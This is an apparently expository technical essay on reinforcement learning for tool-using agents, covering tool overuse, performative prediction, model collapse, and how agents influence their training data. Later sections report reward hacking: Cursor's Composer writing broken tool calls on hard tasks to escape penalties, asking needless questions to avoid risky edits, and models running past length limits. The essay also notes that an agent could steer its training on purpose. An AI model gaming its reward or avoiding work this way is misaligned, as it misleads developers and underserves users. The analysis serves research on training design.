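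An agent can nearly stop using a tool for gathering information without a visible loss of accuracy. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained an agent that could enlarge parts of an image to answer questions about three-dimensional space. The share of attempts that used the tool fell from about 20 to about 2 per cent, while accuracy rose to 59.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues conclude that early tool use works like scaffolding, which helps the agent learn and can then be removed. The evidence for this is weak, because an agent that could never use the tool reached 58.1 per cent, only 1.1 points lower. Extra reward for using the tool produced many more calls but only marginal gains. Encouraging entropy gave the best accuracy, even though tool use still declined.

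Making fewer searches can therefore be an improvement. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent that became more accurate on two browsing benchmarks while making fewer calls when it answered correctly. The average fell from 28.1 to 24.0 calls on one benchmark and from 40.0 to 37.1 on the other. In the six-agent comparison, agents that answered a question correctly made 14 fewer searches on average than those that got it wrong, but found much more of the key evidence.

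### Needless searches

Rewarding correct answers can also lead an agent to make too many tool calls. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), training Qwen2.5-7B on correctness alone raised its average number of tool-call turns from 2.2 to 6.8, which is more than a correct answer should need even by a generous estimate. If calls carry no penalty, an agent that searches, ignores the result and answers correctly from memory still gets full reward. *Search-G1* (2026) therefore tries to estimate separately whether the agent needed to search and whether its answer depended on what it found. The "Unknown" test in MediQ also checks whether the answer depended on what the agent found.

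A bonus for using tools can encourage harmful calls. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for each correct answer that included a tool call, and found that calls increased both where they helped and where they did harm. Suppose an agent solves a task 90 per cent of the time without a tool and 85 per cent with it. The bonus raises the expected reward with the tool from 0.85 to 0.935, above the 0.9 expected without it, so training favours the less accurate method. *VideoSearcher* (2026) combines a bonus that depends on correctness with penalties for repeated searches, and reports that useful searching still increased.

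Instructions are too imprecise to stop only needless information seeking. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), prompts that discouraged tool use also removed calls on hard tasks that needed them. Agents can also ask needless questions for other reasons. One coding agent, discussed later, asked questions to avoid risky edits.

### Unfamiliar situations after a tool call

An agent that keeps using tools meets another difficulty, because their output puts it in situations that its earlier training rarely covered. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) attributes some late failures in training to this. Updates often depend on the ratio between an action's probability under the current policy and under a reference policy, and the noise in the gradient grows with the average squared ratio:

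$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat g]\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^2\right]$$

If the reference gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives it 0.509, the ratio is about 1.02. If the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.010, the difference is the same but the ratio is 10, and its square is 100. A few words with ratios this large after tool calls can dominate an update.

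In small experiments, Microsoft tracked the 95th percentile of the size of the log-ratio, separately for text before and after tool calls. It grew steadily after tool calls but stayed level or fell elsewhere, while average reward, loss and entropy looked normal. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth. These results are Microsoft's own, reported with few figures, and the company describes the experiments as too limited to establish how large the effect usually is. The effect should be weaker for PPO and GRPO, where the ratio normally compares the current policy with a very recent version.

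Training can also cause an agent to format its tool calls incorrectly. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes small models that began to confuse the special markers that open and close a call. Their reward then dropped suddenly, though they kept some of the underlying ability. Supervised training on tool use beforehand made this collapse less common. An agent that appears to have stopped searching may therefore still be trying to search, but in a format that the software doesn't recognise.

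### A filter that decides what the agent executes

Developers may also add a separate component that decides which searches and program runs are worth doing. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small, fast predictor that scores how useful each possible action would be before a large model carries it out. The large model executes only the actions that score above a threshold, and the results then train the predictor. If 10 per cent of the possible actions are useful and the predictor is perfect, execution needs as little as a tenth of the computation.

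In GRPO, such a predictor could save a lot of compute by identifying in advance the tasks whose groups would give no reward signal. Unlike a fixed filter, it could also adapt as the large model improves.

But the loop gives the predictor training labels only for the program runs it accepts, because nobody sees the output of a rejected run. These labels are selective in the same way as the lender's. Suppose the predictor accepts 10 of every 100 runs and all 10 prove useful, but 5 of the 90 it rejects would have been useful too. Its records would show no mistakes, although it missed a third of the useful runs.

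Wang and colleagues limit the proposal to cases with a reliable predictor and accept that it doesn't replace exploration when the predictor is uncertain. But a predictor can also be confidently wrong, so it would be safer to execute a random sample of the rejected actions. In this example, testing 5 per cent of the rejected runs would add 4.5 runs per 100 and reduce the saving from a factor of 10 to about 6.9. Among 1,000 rejected runs, the test would cover 50 and find about three useful ones, enough to show that the filter was making mistakes.

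Combined with self-locking, such a filter could make a temporary weakness last. While the coding agent ignores program output, running programs is a waste, and a well-calibrated predictor will learn to block those runs. The agent then has no output to practise on, so the prediction stays correct for the agent as it is, even if a few hundred runs would have taught it to use the output.

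## What happens when an agent's actions change the world it learns from?

If the world responds only weakly to a model, repeated retraining usually settles on a model that fits the data its own use produces. If the world responds more strongly, retraining may settle, oscillate or diverge. Even if it settles, the resulting model may not be the best available, because retraining fits the current data without accounting for how a different model would have changed it.

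So far the agent's errors have come from not looking at something, but its actions can also change the facts. As we saw, the coding agent's own date parsers can spread through the shared code until many of the reported date problems involve them. Training on those problems makes the agent better at working with its own parsers, so it may write more of them, which makes the effect self-fulfilling. Other effects are self-defeating. If the agent predicts that a nightly job will fail, engineers may repair the job and prevent the failure.

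### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they predict. They start from a distribution map, which assigns to each set of parameters $\theta$ the data distribution $D(\theta)$ that results from using that model. This is the training distribution from earlier, with one simplification: it depends only on the model now in use, so using the same model at two different times gives the same distribution. The model's expected loss on the data it produces is its performative risk:

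$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They collect data while the current model is in use, find the model that fits those data best, put it into use and repeat:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Developers can check stability by comparing all models on the data that the current one produced, but to check optimality they have to compare each model on the data it would produce itself, which they can't observe without putting that model into use.

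Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority would necessarily invalidate itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that this doesn't follow. Suppose the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and changes continuously with the published forecast. Then a plot of the outcome against the forecast must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, so at least one forecast would come true after being published.

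### A coin that responds to predictions

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal with a biased coin. Before each toss the model sees a feature $x$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta x$. The true probability of heads is

$$\tfrac12+(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)\,x$$

where $\mu$ is the bias the coin would have anyway and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly it responds to the model. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result.

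Let $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. Each retraining replaces $\theta$ with the bias in the current data, $0.1+0.25\,\theta$. Starting from zero, $\theta$ goes to 0.1, 0.125 and 0.131, and converges to $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)\approx 0.133$. At this stable point, the model predicts a 63.3 per cent chance of heads when $x=1$, which is the coin's actual chance of landing heads.

The optimal parameter is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)=0.2$. The model then predicts 70 per cent heads, while the coin lands heads only 65 per cent of the time, but its performative risk is lower, at 0.2300 compared with 0.2322. Exaggerating the chance of heads makes the coin more one-sided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the risk by more than the error of five percentage points adds to it. If developers deployed the optimal model and then repeatedly retrained it, $\theta$ would move to 0.15, then to 0.1375, and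 back toward 0.133.

There are two ways to reduce the risk, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means changing the data so that it is easier to predict. Moving from the stable coin model to the optimal one worsens the fit to the current data by 0.0044, but the resulting change in the coin reduces the loss by 0.0067. Ordinary retraining reduces the risk only through learning. A training process that compared models by their results after deployment could also favour steering. The next section discusses whether an agent can learn to steer.

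A self-defeating effect can be harmless. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a route that drivers avoid when the model predicts delays. Suppose the trip normally takes 30 minutes, rain adds 12, and each predicted minute above 30 keeps away enough drivers to shorten the trip by half a minute. If the model predicts 42 minutes in the rain, the trip takes 36. Retraining on that result gives a prediction of 36, and the trip takes 39. The next predictions are 39, 37.5 and 38.25, converging to 38, where the trip also takes 38 minutes. This model is stable, and it is also optimal because its predictions are exactly right, so no other model could have a lower loss.

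### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The distance between two distributions here is the least average distance the data points must move to turn one into the other. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves. The curvature $\gamma$ is the loss's smallest upward curvature in any direction.

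If two models differ by a distance $d$, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, and the slopes of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. If the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, the best-fitting models for the two data sets can differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma$. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about 1,000, while with a ratio of 0.9 the same reduction may take 66 rounds.

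If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. We can adapt one of their examples to the nightly job. The model predicts the probability that the job will fail, and engineers inspect the job whenever that probability is at least one half. The job always fails without inspection and never fails with it. If the model predicts 0, the job fails, and retraining raises the prediction to 1. The engineers then prevent the next failure, and retraining lowers the prediction to 0 again. No stable prediction exists, because the outcome jumps at one half instead of changing gradually.

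The theory also limits how far a stable model can be from an optimal one. If the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the data, the two models are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart. A stable model is therefore a reasonable substitute for an optimal one when the world responds weakly to the model. Without such conditions, a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model.

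To see how cautious the condition is, we can look at the simulated credit-scoring market in the same paper. Perdomo and colleagues took the records of 18,357 people, about 45 per cent of whom had defaulted on a loan. A bank predicts default from ten features by logistic regression. In each round, applicants adjust three of the features (their use of credit lines, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans) to look safer:

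$$x'=x-\varepsilon\theta$$

Applicants change a feature more when the model gives it more weight or when it is easy to change. These changes don't affect whether they default. The bank sees every applicant's outcome, so it isn't training only on accepted cases.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, the parameters ended up close to the optimum for a small $\varepsilon$ and oscillated for a large one. The loss had a curvature of about 0.054 and a smoothness of at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.027. Updating the model by one gradient step per round also worked for small $\varepsilon$, although none of the values tested met the condition that Perdomo and colleagues had proved for that method. Retraining can therefore converge at values of $\varepsilon$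 well outside those the guarantees cover. However, only the initial records were real, and Perdomo and colleagues chose the rule for how applicants respond.

Developers can also control how often they deploy a new model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare deploying after every gradient step with taking many steps on data from the same deployed model before deploying again. Both methods converge when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1. In their experiments, frequent deployment generally worked better when the world responded weakly to the model, and infrequent deployment worked better when it responded strongly.

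### Stable signals

A model often strongly influences the world it learns from. For example, a video platform shows people the videos it expects them to watch, so its predictions strongly affect how long people watch each one. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can still recover something true about the videos.

He assumes that the average watch time for a video is $\alpha f^*+\beta f_t$. Here $f^*$ is a quality of the video that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal, and $f_t$ is the current prediction. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the strength of each influence (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the smoothness above). The platform retrains by minimizing squared error plus a penalty $\delta f^2$ on large predictions. Without the penalty, the best prediction is the average watch time itself. The penalty divides it by $1+\delta$,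 so

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

The table follows one video with $f^*=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, starting from a prediction of 3.

| Round | $\beta=0.8$, no penalty | $\beta=1.2$, no penalty | $\beta=1.2$, $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 3.80 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.76 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 5.91 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 23.8 | 0.92 |
| Limit | 1 | none | 0.67 |

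In the first case, the model's influence is four times as strong as the video's quality, but the influence of the starting prediction shrinks by a fifth in every round while the quality keeps contributing. In the second, each prediction raises the next by more than its own size, and the loop runs away. The penalty in the third case brings the factor back down to $1.2/1.5=0.8$. In general, retraining converges from every starting point when $|\beta|<1+\delta$, and the limit is

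$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,f^*$$

The limit depends on the penalty, so the absolute prediction of 0.67 has little meaning, but the loop does recover the relative quality of the videos. Suppose a second video has twice the quality, but the platform initially predicts 0 for it and 3 for the first. With $\beta=1.2$ and $\delta=0.5$, the prediction for the better video moves ahead in round eight and ends up twice as high. Without the penalty, the worse video stays ahead forever and the gap keeps growing. Hardt also shows that a platform can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using a penalty. The relative predictions then converge for any positive $\beta$, unless the initial predictions are exactly the reverse of the stable signal. Convergence is slower when the model has more influence.

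This works only if some part of the outcome is independent of the model. If $\alpha$ is zero, the penalty shrinks all predictions by the same factor, so the initial ranking never changes. Every case must also keep appearing in the data. The platform can show a video rarely, because with unlimited data its recorded average watch time stays the same. If the platform never shows the video, the records contain no watch time to learn from.

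Recovering relative quality also depends on all videos responding equally to promotion. Hardt's formulas allow the response to vary between videos. Retraining may still converge in that case, but the ranking can be wrong. For example, with the penalty still at 0.5, if a video of quality 1 has $\beta=1.2$ and a video of quality 2 has $\beta=0.8$, the first prediction converges to 0.67 and the second to 0.57. The worse video ranks higher because promotion helps it more, and further retraining will not change this.

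Hardt describes a platform where 90 per cent of a click depends on the display ranking and 10 per cent on quality, and concludes that retraining will eventually settle on quality. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=0.9$ and no penalty, it takes about 22 rounds to remove 90 per cent of the initial error. The conclusion is sound under his assumptions, but it requires the response to be equal across items and the environment to stay the same for that long. For environments that keep changing, he proves only that the effect of the starting prediction fades, and the predictions need not settle. A later section discusses the separate question of whether the effect of an agent's starting aims also fades.

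### From predictions to actions

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend these ideas to agents that act over many steps. When developers put a policy $\pi$ into use, both the rewards and the way situations follow from actions may change. Let $V_{\pi}^{\pi'}$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi'$ in the environment that $\pi$ produces. A stable policy maximizes reward in the environment it produces, and an optimal policy does best when each policy is judged in its own environment:

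$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V_{\pi_S}^{\pi'},\qquad \pi_P\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V_{\pi'}^{\pi'}$$

Their simplest example has one situation and two actions. We can read it as the coding agent's choice between improving the shared date library and patching the user's file. Let $\theta$ be the share of attempts in which it improves the library. The rewards are

$$r(\text{library})=\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta,\qquad r(\text{patch})=\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$$

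A better library makes patches easier and leaves less to gain from further improvements. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, an agent that improves the library a quarter of the time earns 0.45 from doing so and 0.55 from patching. Its average of 0.525 is the highest any mix can achieve. But training on these results favours patching, so the agent gradually stops improving the library. Both actions then earn 0.5, so the data no longer favour either one. Always patching is stable, although the agent earned 5 per cent more before retraining.

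The ordinary policy gradient also has this problem. It leaves out the agent's lasting effects on its environment, so an agent gets no credit for improving the conditions it will later work in.

To guarantee that retraining converges, Mandal and colleagues add a penalty that favours spreading the agent's visits over different situations and actions. Its strength $\lambda$ must satisfy

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-g)^4}$$

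Here $S$ is the number of situations, $g$ is the discount factor, and $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ measure how strongly the rewards and the transitions between situations respond to the agent's behaviour. For 10 situations, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, $\lambda$ has to be above about 2 million. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would far outweigh it. The theorem guarantees that retraining converges if the penalty is strong enough, but it doesn't show that a penalty of practical size is enough.

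Coverage becomes a problem again when developers learn from a finite number of rollouts. After the environment responds, they see it only through the current policy's rollouts, so Mandal and colleagues assume that these overlap sufficiently with the behaviour they want to evaluate. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the analysis from separate estimates for each situation to a setting with linear structure, but it also requires a coverage condition when data are finite.

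Those methods aim only at stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) proposes a method that can reach an optimal policy. The method compares slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, and moves toward the better one. In the library example, the average reward is 0.509 when the agent improves the library in 5 per cent of attempts and 0.516 when it does so in 10 per cent, so the method would increase the share of attempts spent on improvement.

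The guarantee holds only if the entropy bonus is strong compared with the environment's response and every policy reaches every situation often enough. The resulting policy is optimal for reward plus the bonus, but may not be optimal for reward alone. Comparing policies is also slow, because developers have to deploy each one and wait for the world to respond. For example, the benefits of a better library might take months to appear in a code base.

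### Low regret and stability

A result from 2026 drops all assumptions about how the world responds. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study a learner that uses a model $\theta_t$ in round $t$, sees a data point $z_t$ and then updates the model. Its regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the loss of the best single model in hindsight:

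$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta_t)-\min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta)$$

Suppose the developers keep all $T$ models and choose one at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable, in expectation, to within $\text{Regret}_T/T$, which means that on the data the mixture produces, no single model would have had an average loss lower than the mixture's by more than that amount. If this average regret goes to zero, the mixture becomes as stable as we like.

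The proof works because the guarantees of standard low-regret methods hold even against an opponent who sees the current model before choosing the next data point. A world that responds to predictions can be no worse than that opponent. The remaining difference is between the loss on the observed data points and the expected loss, and it averages out to zero.

The nightly job, which had no stable prediction, shows why a mixture helps. If the team retrains on all past nights instead of only the last one, the predictions run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, converging to one half. A random choice among these predictions becomes nearly stable and, in this example, also comes close to the lowest possible performative risk.

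But this does not make the outcome good for the team. The predictions alternate between one half and slightly less, so the engineers inspect the job every other night and it fails on the nights in between. Predicting 1 every night would prevent every failure, but the prediction would always be wrong, with a squared error of 1 instead of about 0.25. Stability and optimality are relative to the loss that the developers chose, which here measures how accurate the predictions are, not whether the job works.

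The result also covers worlds with memory, where the data depend on all the models used so far. This is closer to the case of the date parsers, which stay in the shared code after the developers replace the agent that wrote them. However, the result still compares models in hindsight, by how well they would have done on the same bug reports. It doesn't account for the different reports that an agent with better habits would have led to.

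### What changes in a deep network

As we saw with the lender, the guarantees from Perdomo and colleagues require a loss with a minimum curvature, which deep networks lack. Very different parameters can fit the same data about equally well, so a small change in the data may lead training to a distant set of parameters. The argument that each round brings the model closer to a stable point then no longer applies. The distance between parameters also doesn't reliably predict how the world will respond, because two networks with very different parameters can behave alike.

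Hardt avoids part of this difficulty by following the predictions instead of the parameters. But his main results assume that each round finds the best prediction for every case, as it would with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit each case separately. In a network, as with Q-learning, fitting the heavily promoted videos can worsen predictions for rare ones. His results for training by gradient steps cover linear models with squared error.

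Low regret leads to stability even when the loss isn't simple, so the result would apply to any network whose training provably had low regret. But the known low-regret guarantees that Farina and Perdomo use cover convex losses and similar cases, not deep networks. Developers also normally deploy the latest version of a model instead of choosing at random among all earlier ones, and the latest version may not be stable even when the random choice is.

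None of these theorems guarantees that training a language-model agent on its own rollouts will converge. They also don't imply that it will diverge, since the credit-scoring simulation converged under conditions the guarantees did not cover. The theorems are most useful for identifying factors that matter, such as how strongly the world responds to the agent, how much of the outcome is independent of it, and which cases still appear in the data.

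### Training on model-generated text

Language models also change their future training data by adding text to the internet. Model collapse is the decline that can follow when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions vary, and counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than if it had been trained on the same amount of natural data.

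Rare content disappears first, as *Context Collapse* (2026) explains. Suppose one document in 1,000 describes an unusual date format, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents that the previous model wrote. Even if the previous model writes about the format at exactly the original rate, the next training set has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no such document. After that, a model that only reproduces its training data cannot bring the format back. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists this sampling error and two other sources of error, which are models that cannot represent the data exactly and training that fails to find the best fit. All three kinds of error accumulate over generations.

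Real data can prevent the decline. In Hardt's analysis, they act as the stable signal. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of real text and $\lambda$ the share of each training set that comes from the latest model. With unlimited data and perfect training,

$$P_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)P^*+\lambda P_t,\qquad P_t-P^*=\lambda^t\,(P_0-P^*)$$

With 10 per cent fresh real text, half of any initial error is gone after seven generations. If $\lambda=1$, the formula predicts that the model never changes, so the collapse researchers observe in this case must come from errors the formula leaves out.

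Those errors also mean that a small share of real data may not be enough in practice. In a simulation in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of a common type of image generator, the generated samples spread further from the true distribution with each round, even with 10 per cent fresh data per generation.

Developers can also add new text to the old instead of replacing it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* cites several studies in which this reduced collapse. If the original 1,000 documents stay in the training set, the one about the unusual date format can't disappear, although its share shrinks as generated text accumulates. But old errors stay in the pool too. With 10 per cent real text in each addition, Hardt's formula implies that halving the remaining error takes about 1,000 times as many generations as have already passed.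 This matters little if the pool began with good real text, because there is little error to correct.

*Context Collapse* also reports an objection that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training set-ups. The objection seems right for the most extreme scenario, because a developer who has the original text has little reason to throw it away.

The coding agent writes much of its own training data, but its rollouts also contain program output and test results that it did not write. These can serve as fresh real data as long as the tests are independent of the agent. If the agent also writes the tests, it may make the same mistake about dates in the code and the test, and passing the test would then be no evidence that the code handles dates correctly.

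## Can an agent learn to influence which data it is trained on?

Yes, and it can do so without knowing that it is in training. If the developers' pipeline discards certain kinds of records, ordinary training updates can teach the agent to produce records of that kind when it would otherwise fail. Developers who repeatedly keep the best of several versions of an agent can also end up selecting a version that makes its own later tasks easier. An agent that understood how its training works could in principle do either on purpose.

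### Broken tool calls at Cursor

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trains its coding agent Composer partly on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how this works and two ways it went wrong. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include the underlying data.

Each training cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns their responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, tests whether the new version has become worse, and releases it if it has not. The short cycle keeps the data almost fully on-policy, but the signal is still noisy, and each update needs a large batch.

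Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or error ranges, and they don't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in a valid format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for those attempts. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

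A short calculation shows why discarding had this effect. Suppose Composer would succeed at a task with probability 0.2, and that success earns +1 and failure −1. An honest attempt then earns on average

$$0.2\times(+1)+0.8\times(-1)=-0.6$$

A discarded record contributes nothing to the update, which has the same effect as a reward of zero. Since zero is better than −0.6, training favours the broken call.

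In the simple softmax policy from earlier, let $q$ be the probability of an honest attempt, $p$ its chance of success and $z$ the gap between the scores of the two actions. The expected gradient on $z$ is

$$q(1-q)(2p-1)$$

This is negative when $p$ is below one half and positive when it is above. The same update rule therefore trains the agent to attempt easy tasks and break its calls on hard ones, as long as it can tell them apart. The agent does not need to know about the discarding rule.

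The factor $q(1-q)$ also makes the habit easy to miss at first. With $p=0.2$ and a step size of 1, the share of honest attempts takes about 180 updates to fall from 99 to 50 per cent, but only about 22 more to reach 10 per cent.

Real training usually subtracts an average from the reward to get an "advantage", and the result depends on which average is used. If developers compare several attempts at the same task and leave out the discarded ones, the remaining advantages add up to zero, so training doesn't directly push the agent towards broken calls. But such groups are hard to form from user requests, because a user normally makes a request once. If the average covers easy and hard tasks together, honest attempts at hard tasks still score below it. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they compute advantages.

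The penalty for a broken call also has to be large enough. Counting it as a failure gives it −1, which is worse than the −0.6 for trying. With a penalty of −0.5, the broken call would still score better than trying. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, gives a fixed penalty of −0.5 to attempts that run out of tokens. This may not be a fault in *RUBAS*, because its other rewards are on a different scale, but the same comparison applies to any fixed penalty.

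### Questions in place of risky edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But according to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to put off edits never reversed, and without a correction the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

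They don't explain the quirk, but it could arise if developers score each edit against the average edit, while questions contribute nothing. Suppose users' chances of accepting an edit are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so edits below that get negative advantages, and the agent learns to ask questions instead. The remaining edits have an average chance of 0.75, so those between 0.5 and 0.75 now get negative advantages too. Each round halves the number of edits, and after five rounds the agent edits in only 3 per cent of cases. If questions counted as actions with a reward of zero, and edits still earned +1 or −1, the agent would continue to edit in half of cases.

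Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in front of real users. An agent that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users who want to get work done will object, and each attempt becomes in effect a bug report. The argument is weaker for these two cases because the agent's behaviour kept the user's judgement out of the reward. A user's complaint about a broken call could not affect training while the pipeline was discarding that record.

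Cursor has since added a more direct way to correct tool calls. According to The Indian Express's *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), when Composer 2.5 calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training process inserts a short hint at that point and uses the model's improved response as a target. Cursor also warned that training on more synthetic tasks had led to more reward hacking.

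### Answers that run past the limit

Length limits can create a similar incentive. If a model reaches the token limit before it finishes, it leaves no answer to check. Some developers exclude these attempts from the update because the model might have reached a correct answer with more tokens.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares three ways for GRPO to handle attempts that hit the length limit. The table gives the advantages for a group of eight attempts, of which two finish correctly, three finish with a wrong answer and three hit the limit.

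| Treatment of cut-off attempts | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Count in the group average, but have no effect of their own | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Left out of both | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 |

Under the first two rules, finished attempts gain on balance. Under the third, their advantages add up to zero, so nothing in the reward discourages the model from running past the limit. The Skywork team writes overall accuracy as a product:

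$$\text{accuracy}=\text{share finished}\times\text{accuracy of finished attempts}$$

Leaving out the cut-off attempts allows training to raise a model's accuracy on the attempts it finishes while the share it finishes falls. If a model goes from finishing 60 per cent of its attempts and getting 50 per cent of those right to finishing 40 per cent and getting 65 per cent of those right, its overall accuracy falls from 30 to 26 per cent.

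The team saw this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When they left cut-off attempts out completely, accuracy on finished attempts rose, but so did the share of cut-off attempts, and overall training accuracy fell. They describe this as an apparent form of reward hacking. When they later tested the models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, all three rules gave the same accuracy on AIME 2024, so leaving attempts out brought no lasting benefit.

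Results from other projects conflict. The DeepSWE project recommended leaving cut-off attempts out of training for stability, but the later *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that doing so made a coding agent's reward decline until training collapsed. The results may differ because attempts run long for different reasons. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent was often stuck in a loop, and discarding those attempts removed the examples that would have taught it to stop looping. *SearchArt* (2026) describes a search agent whose over-long attempts often came from repetitive, unproductive searches, so its developers penalized those searches instead of discarding the attempts.

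Long attempts can also be good. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tested a rule that leaves out a cut-off attempt only if it doesn't repeat itself and its answer isn't wrong. This gave better final performance than leaving out all cut-off attempts or none. In Verma's small-scale training, described earlier, many sound attempts hit the length limit. Discarding them removed most of the batch, left too few attempts per group to compare, and stopped the reward from improving. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

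An agent doesn't always learn to exploit a rule that discards some of its training data. *PyVision-RL* (2026) describes agents that write code to analyse images. The training process removes rollouts with broken code before each update, partly because they can crash the training software. The paper reports that the image agent's accuracy and number of tool calls both rose throughout training. The agents were trained with a form of GRPO, so the incentive to break code may have been weak from the start.

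### When discarding does no harm

According to *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a study of robot training, developers can drop feedback without changing the average update if the dropped part would have averaged zero, given everything that training retains. For example, once a robot has knocked a glass off the table and broken it, nothing it does next can change the outcome. Penalizing its later actions for the failure only adds noise, so dropping those penalties leaves the average update the same. Composer's broken calls did not meet this condition, because counting them as failures would have made them less common.

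The effect of discarding records also depends on how training uses the ones it keeps. *SWE-MeM* (2026) prepares data for a coding agent by keeping only attempts that pass the tests, then masking faulty steps within them, including invalid tool calls. If the agent is trained only to imitate the remaining steps, masked steps become less common relative to the others. The agent then also has no reason to break a call to avoid blame, because failures carry no penalty. An honest attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success might contribute to training, while one that ends in a broken call cannot.

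However, keeping only successes removes hard tasks in another way. Suppose the coding agent makes one attempt at each of 500 easy tasks, which it solves 90 per cent of the time, and 500 hard ones, which it solves 10 per cent of the time. The filter keeps about 450 easy records and 50 hard ones, so hard tasks fall from half of the attempts to a tenth of the training data. If the agent solved only 1 per cent of the hard tasks, they would make up about 1 per cent of the data. As with Composer, the tasks the agent is worst at mostly disappear from its training, and the remaining records all show passing tests.

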